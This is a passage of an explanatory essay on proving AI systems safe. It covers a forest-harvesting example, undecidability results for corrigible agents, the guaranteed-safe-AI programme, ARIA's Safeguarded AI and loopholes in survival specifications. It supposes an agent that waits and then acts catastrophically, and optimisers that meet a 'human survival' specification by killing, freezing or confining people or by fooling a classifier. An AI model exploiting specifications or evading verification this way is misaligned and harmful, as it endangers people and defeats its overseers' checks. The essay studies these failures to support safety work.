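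Suppose the forest grows by 40 a year, not the 50 the machine assumes. Under the original rule, the stock falls to 190 in the first year. If the machine measures the stock every year, it then takes only 10 a year and the stock stays at 190, which is below the floor by the size of the error. If it relies on its own calculations, it calculates that the stock is still 200 and keeps taking 20. The real stock then shrinks by 10 a year and runs out 19 years after the first.

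Designers can protect against this by using the lowest plausible growth instead of their best estimate. With a figure of 35, the guarantee holds for any growth of 35 or more. But if growth might be as low as 25, people's own use could exceed it, and nobody can guarantee the floor for ever. Designers could then only keep a larger reserve. A stock of 300 would last 20 such years before it fell to 200.

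Treating growth as a fixed number is a worse mistake. Real forests grow in proportion to what is already there, at least while they have room. If this one grows by 5% a year, then it grows by 50 when the stock is 1,000, so the designers' measurement is exactly right on the day the machine starts. The original rule then leads to this:

| Year | Stock at start | Growth | People need | Machine takes | Stock at end |
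|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 820 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 160 |
| 3 | 160 | 8 | 30 | 0 | 138 |
| 8 | 38 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 30 | 0 | none |

The machine measures the stock every year, obeys the rule and takes nothing after the second year, but the forest is still gone in the ninth. Growth of 5% replaces the 30 that people use each year only if the stock is at least 600, so a stock above 200 but below 600 is acceptable at first and cannot remain so. Mathematicians call the stocks of 600 or more the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system acceptable for ever. A rule based on the kernel would have let the machine take 420 in the first year and nothing after that.

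The designers' estimate was correct until the machine acted on it. Nobody had cut the forest on that scale before, so past measurements did not reveal the problem. The rule also doesn't restrict what else the machine does. Even if the machine took no logs, its factories could dry out the climate and halve the growth rate to 2.5%. The smallest viable stock would then be 1,200, which is more than the forest ever held.

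### Proofs about programs

Even a correct rule protects people only if the software follows it. One way to enforce the rule is to put it in a separate program that acts as a gate. The AI system can request any amount of wood, and the gate releases either the request or the limit, whichever is smaller. It is easy to prove that these few lines of code never release more than the limit, and the proof holds whatever the AI system's goal is and however it works. But it doesn't cover wood that the system gets some other way, for example by persuading somebody to cut it.

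Proving the same thing about the AI system itself is much harder. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to "never takes more than the limit" because some programs have that property and others don't.

Nayebi proves a version of this for corrigible agents. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop. Nayebi takes an arbitrary program and builds an agent that does nothing until the program stops, then does something catastrophic. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether the program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Nayebi extends this result to show that no current proposal for using AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems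 can certify every possible agent as safe for an unlimited time.

Safety is easier to check over a limited time. Nayebi proves that a randomised procedure can efficiently test an agent for violations over a fixed number of steps, with a small chance of error. It can do so without revealing anything about the agent except whether it is safe, so a company would not have to disclose its model to the inspector. Nayebi has in mind horizons like those of current safety tests, which run for thousands of tokens. A check of that length would pass a pump that takes 20 years to empty an aquifer. Rare failures are also hard to catch by sampling. Three million trial runs without a disaster show with about 95% confidence that the disaster rate is below one in a million, but an agent that runs billions of times needs a much lower rate.

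Undecidability rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones written with a proof in mind. For example, a programmer can make it obvious that a program stops by limiting how many times each loop can repeat. Developers can refuse to run any program without a proof. They will reject some safe programs this way, but they never need to settle the undecidable cases.

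Nayebi's impossible case is an agent altered by an attacker, so nobody designed it to be provable. Nayebi would have any machines that a provable agent builds inherit its five goals, so that the theorems cover them too. However, Nayebi doubts that people would generally build only provable agents, and expects them to rely on statistical guarantees and on detecting and responding to failures.

### Guaranteed safe AI

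*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines these kinds of check in a research programme whose supporters include Russell, Bengio and Omohundro. A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The specification states precisely which conditions the system must never violate. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. In the forest example, the equation for next year's stock is the world model, "*R* never falls below *F*" is the specification, and the year-by-year argument is the proof.

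Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for proofs with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers with a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

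The programme allows weaker and stronger versions of each part. The world model can range from a simulator that nobody understands to a description formally derived from the laws of physics. The specification can cover one narrow property or everything humans might want in every situation. The proof can range from a sound limit on the chance of failure to an argument short enough for a person to read.

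Dalrymple and colleagues describe an especially thorough version that Max Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed in 2023. It starts with simple physical parts, such as sensors and memory chips, each with a proof that it works as specified and reveals any tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems and prove that each combination is safe. Early products might include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a set area. These would help people who wanted to limit a machine, and their specifications are far simpler than one for human survival.

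The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error each year, this lower bound is 90% over a century but only 37% over a thousand years. The guarantee also requires knowing ε under the conditions that the machine itself will create. In the forest, the error was practically zero before the machine started and enormous once it had cut down most of the trees.

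Their second reply is that a machine able to defeat humanity must be able to predict the world reliably, so accurate models must be possible. This seems right, but it shows only that the machine could have such a model, and people would need one they could read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing everything people might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. But the more possibilities the proof has to cover, the less the machine can do. If people in the forest might use anything between 20 and 40 a year, designers would have to assume 40, and the smallest viable stock would rise from 600 to 800.

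A perfect model of physical laws would not be enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether a molecule is poisonous to humans without facts about human cells. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists reliable simplifications of physical laws as hard to construct.

They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes its assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because someone reading the forest proof can see that it treats growth as constant and can object, which is much harder when the same assumption is inside a trained network.

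Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is backing this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

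Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, according to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The plan still lists energy grids, water supply and ecological modelling as possible later uses, but the programme is due to end in 2027. Secure software could make it harder for an AI system to break into a power grid, but it would not show how much energy or water the system could safely take.

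### Cheaper proofs

Proofs about software have become much easier to produce. They used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

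In the blog post *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains why language models are suited to writing proofs even though they make mistakes. A small program checks every proof and rejects any that is invalid, so the model can try again and people only have to trust the checker.

People still have to trust the statement that the model has proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs end normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. The requirement is clear, and the world model describes a computer that people designed and documented, but real hardware can depart from that model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical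 properties of the chips.

Nobody designed or documented the soil, the oceans or the human body. Faster proof methods would have produced the forest rule sooner but would not have revealed that growth depends on the stock. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a company that verifies software, observe that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Ammann expects the same, and wants new tools to help people check these choices for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

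### Writing down human survival

Survival alone should be easier to describe than everything people value. A first attempt at a specification might read:

*For every time t and every human i alive at t, the supplies within i's reach are at least F.*

Here *F* is the food, water, air and warmth that one person needs. If no humans are left, the statement about "every human" is true, because there is no one who lacks *F*. A machine could therefore meet the specification by killing everyone at once. Designers can fix this by requiring a minimum number of living humans, but then they have to define "living", and an optimiser would look for the arrangement that met the definition and left it the most resources.

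| Specification | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Every living human has enough supplies | Nobody is left alive |
| There are also at least 8 billion humans whose bodies doctors could in principle revive | Frozen bodies |
| Their hearts are beating and they are awake for part of each day | People in cells |
| Each has 100 square metres and can move around a shared territory | A guarded reservation |
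| A trained network confirms that they are human | Cheaper things that the network accepts |

The second version looks less foolish because surgeons sometimes stop a patient's heart, and designers would not want the machine to count that patient as dead. But frozen bodies don't eat, so the machine could meet the requirement for supplies by leaving a box of food beside each freezer.

Requiring a heartbeat and waking hours rules out freezing people but not confining them to cells. The fourth version requires that people have room to move. At 100 square metres each, 8 billion people would need 800,000 square kilometres, which is roughly the area of Turkey and about half a percent of the world's land. An optimiser that had other uses for the land would give them no more than that.

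None of these versions protects particular people. The machine could kill someone who ate a lot and raise someone smaller in their place, since the total would stay the same. A register of everyone alive on the starting date would prevent this but would leave out children born later. The specification would also have to allow for ordinary deaths, about 60 million a year, because no verifier could prove that nobody will ever die. Ammann suggests stating limits on harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. That makes the proof possible, but doing nothing can also be disastrous, which is also a problem with impact penalties.

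A definition of "human" can be too broad or too narrow. One based on DNA might include a dish of human cells, while a narrower one might exclude people with unusual genes. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss specifications that use a trained neural network to recognise concepts too hard to define by hand. The proof would then guarantee only that the network keeps classifying something as human. A strong optimiser could search for objects that the network labels human but that need less than a person does, such as a heated mannequin. It could also change people a little in each generation so that they needed less food and space but were still labelled human.

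If the designers also required that people control their own land, they would be aiming for more than survival. They would then have to specify what counts as a free decision, and rule out a machine that steers people's decisions by persuading them or choosing what they learn.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with this work by criticising proposed specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. A current model could probably point out the freezers at once. This should remove many mistakes. However, although a proof checker can reject every invalid proof, no program can confirm that a specification has no loopholes left, because what counts as a loophole depends on what people meant by the specification.

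People would also have to agree on how much risk to accept, since most guarantees about the physical world would only limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues think societies should ideally decide this together. With 8 billion people alive, a limit of one in a million per year on the chance of human extinction would still allow 8,000 expected deaths a year. Some people would accept that risk in return for cures that save millions, while others would not let anyone build the machine.
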